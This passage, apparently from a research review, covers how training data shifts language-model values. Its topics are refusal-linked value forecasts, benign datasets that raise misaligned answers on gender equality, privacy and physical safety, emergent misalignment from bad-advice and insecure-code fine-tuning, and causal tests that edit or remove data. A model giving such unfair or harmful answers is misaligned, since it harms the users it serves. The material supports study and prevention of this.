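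The researchers gave each value a refusal score, the share of refusals among the example answers that most favoured it. These scores correlated strongly with the value rankings of many leading models, positively for Claude models and negatively for Gemini 2.5 Pro and Grok 4. The researchers then rebuilt the test with questions that Claude 3.7 Sonnet did not refuse and example answers that contained no refusals.

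The forecasts still mostly correlated positively with the actual changes. But the changes also still followed the old refusal scores, though less closely, which suggests that a broader concern with safety connects the same values. The forecasts sometimes matched the changes better than the refusal scores did, so they captured more than refusal alone. They could also predict whether refusal-related values would rise or fall, which a fixed refusal score can't do. However, the main directions that the value vectors share sometimes worked slightly better than the full vectors. The method may therefore detect a few broad tendencies, and there is less evidence that it can tell 265 values apart.

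### Harmless data with harmful effects

If a behaviour appears in only one context in the training data, the model may not learn where that behaviour is inappropriate. *Aligned Data Can Induce Misalignment via Context Confusion* tested this with datasets of 1,000 appropriate answers. One dataset encourages researchers to keep and share their data, which is good advice for research but not for an app that holds private information. The table shows the range of misaligned answers across four models with 3 to 8 billion parameters.

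| Training data | Test questions | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choosing farm animals by sex | Gender equality | 0.6–3.4% | 29.2–51.1% |
| Keeping and sharing research data | User privacy | 0.2–2.4% | 11.9–31.2% |
| Descriptions of dangerous acts, such as animals jumping off cliffs | Physical safety | 6.3–25.8% | 17.0–31.4% |

Behaviour on general alignment tests hardly changed, so a developer who ran only those tests could easily miss the problem. In the privacy experiment, adding up to 4,000 general safety examples did not reliably help, but adding 50 good answers about user privacy brought the rate back to where it had been before training.

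The researchers conclude that a model's alignment is hard to predict by inspecting its training data alone. The rates in the table are probably higher than a developer would normally see, because they wrote the test questions to mirror the training examples. They also found the effect in Dolly, an existing instruction dataset. They selected 391 examples that compare options and pick one, such as the vehicle to avoid if you don't want a flat tyre. Training on these examples made models more likely to give unfair answers about groups of people than training on 391 random Dolly examples did.

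Training and test questions had similar activations in the base model. To test whether this similarity was a cause of misalignment, the researchers subtracted the average activations for the test questions from those for the training questions during fine-tuning. This greatly reduced misalignment in most cases, but the models also learned the training data somewhat less well, which may explain part of the reduction.

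### Emergent misalignment as ordinary learning

Li, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, argue that emergent misalignment is also ordinary learning from the data, and that it spreads most to prompts that resemble the training prompts. For 822 questions from real users, they measured how far the base model's activations on each question were from its average activations on the training prompts. Across 12 combinations of model and harmful dataset, the trained models gave less harmful answers to more distant questions, with an average rank correlation of −0.73 between distance and harmfulness. The base models' answers showed almost no such pattern.

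The correlation would be weaker for individual questions, because Li and colleagues averaged the scores over groups of up to 20 and reported the layer that gave the best results. Distance may also be a proxy for how open-ended a question is. For the three datasets of bad advice, the questions closer to the training data tended to be open-ended, which leaves more room for a harmful answer. Insecure code showed no strong pattern of this kind. Because the distance depends only on the training prompts, the method would make the same forecasts for good and bad advice on the same questions. A developer must therefore already know that a dataset causes misalignment before using the method to predict where it will appear.

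Li and colleagues also retrained on the same content in a different format. In one dataset, a sentence expressing fondness for out-of-tune recorder solos became a Python function that returns that sentence. On average, data in code format caused about half as much misalignment as data in the form of advice or chat, a difference that a forecaster who considered only the content would miss.

They reject the idea that training simply gives the model an evil persona. Models they instructed to be evil showed no consistent relationship between distance and harmfulness. In OLMo, the direction associated with misalignment after training on insecure code was almost unrelated to the one found after training on bad medical advice. Removing the insecure-code direction from the medical model raised its rate of misaligned answers from 4.5% to 15.3%. This is good evidence against a single direction for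 misalignment that works in every model. Personas may still contribute, since removing persona directions throughout fine-tuning prevented misalignment in the Qwen experiment described earlier. Similarity to the training data could determine when a persona appears.

### Testing causes by changing the data

Geneticists depend on the random inheritance of variants, and Veller and Coop note that geneticists can't randomise people's environments. But developers can include training examples at random, edit one feature while keeping the rest the same, and retrain the model. Several studies in this report did so.

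| Study | Change made before retraining | What the comparison tests |
|---|---|---|
| Murray and colleagues | More or fewer examples that reject or accept claims about inventions | Whether these examples cause the denial of true claims |
| Li and colleagues | Same content in a different format | Effect of format |
| Villegas-Suarez and colleagues | Same false claims, written under different instructions | Effect of presentation |
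| Paulo and colleagues | Influential examples removed, compared with random removal | Effect of those examples |
| Chen and colleagues | Rows behind a forecast removed, compared with random removal | Effect of those rows |

Removing whole examples shows whether they matter, but finding out which of their features matters requires editing one feature while keeping the others the same. Turning medical advice into code, for instance, may also make it shorter, so a resulting change in the model's behavior could come from the difference in length.

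The main accuracy figures for forecasting methods, including the R² of 0.9 that Bhalla and colleagues report, show only correlation. Chen and colleagues' regression relies on a dataset's breadth score, but high-scoring datasets also differ from low-scoring ones in many other ways. The values study tested the effect of some data by retraining models on selected halves of datasets and on swapped preference pairs, but its forecasts for individual values are correlational. These methods can still be useful for screening datasets similar to those in the studies, but they provide weaker evidence about what a developer should change.

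A developer can sometimes remove a misleading correlation from the data. Suppose all the refusals in a dataset are in paragraphs and all the helpful answers are in lists. The developer could rewrite each response as either paragraphs or a list, chosen at random, so that format no longer indicates whether to refuse. To measure the effect of format itself, the developer could train one model on responses written only as paragraphs and another on the same responses written only as lists, and repeat both runs with several seeds.

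Both approaches require someone to suspect that format matters. No complete list of text features exists, so a developer can test only those that a person has thought of or a search tool has identified.
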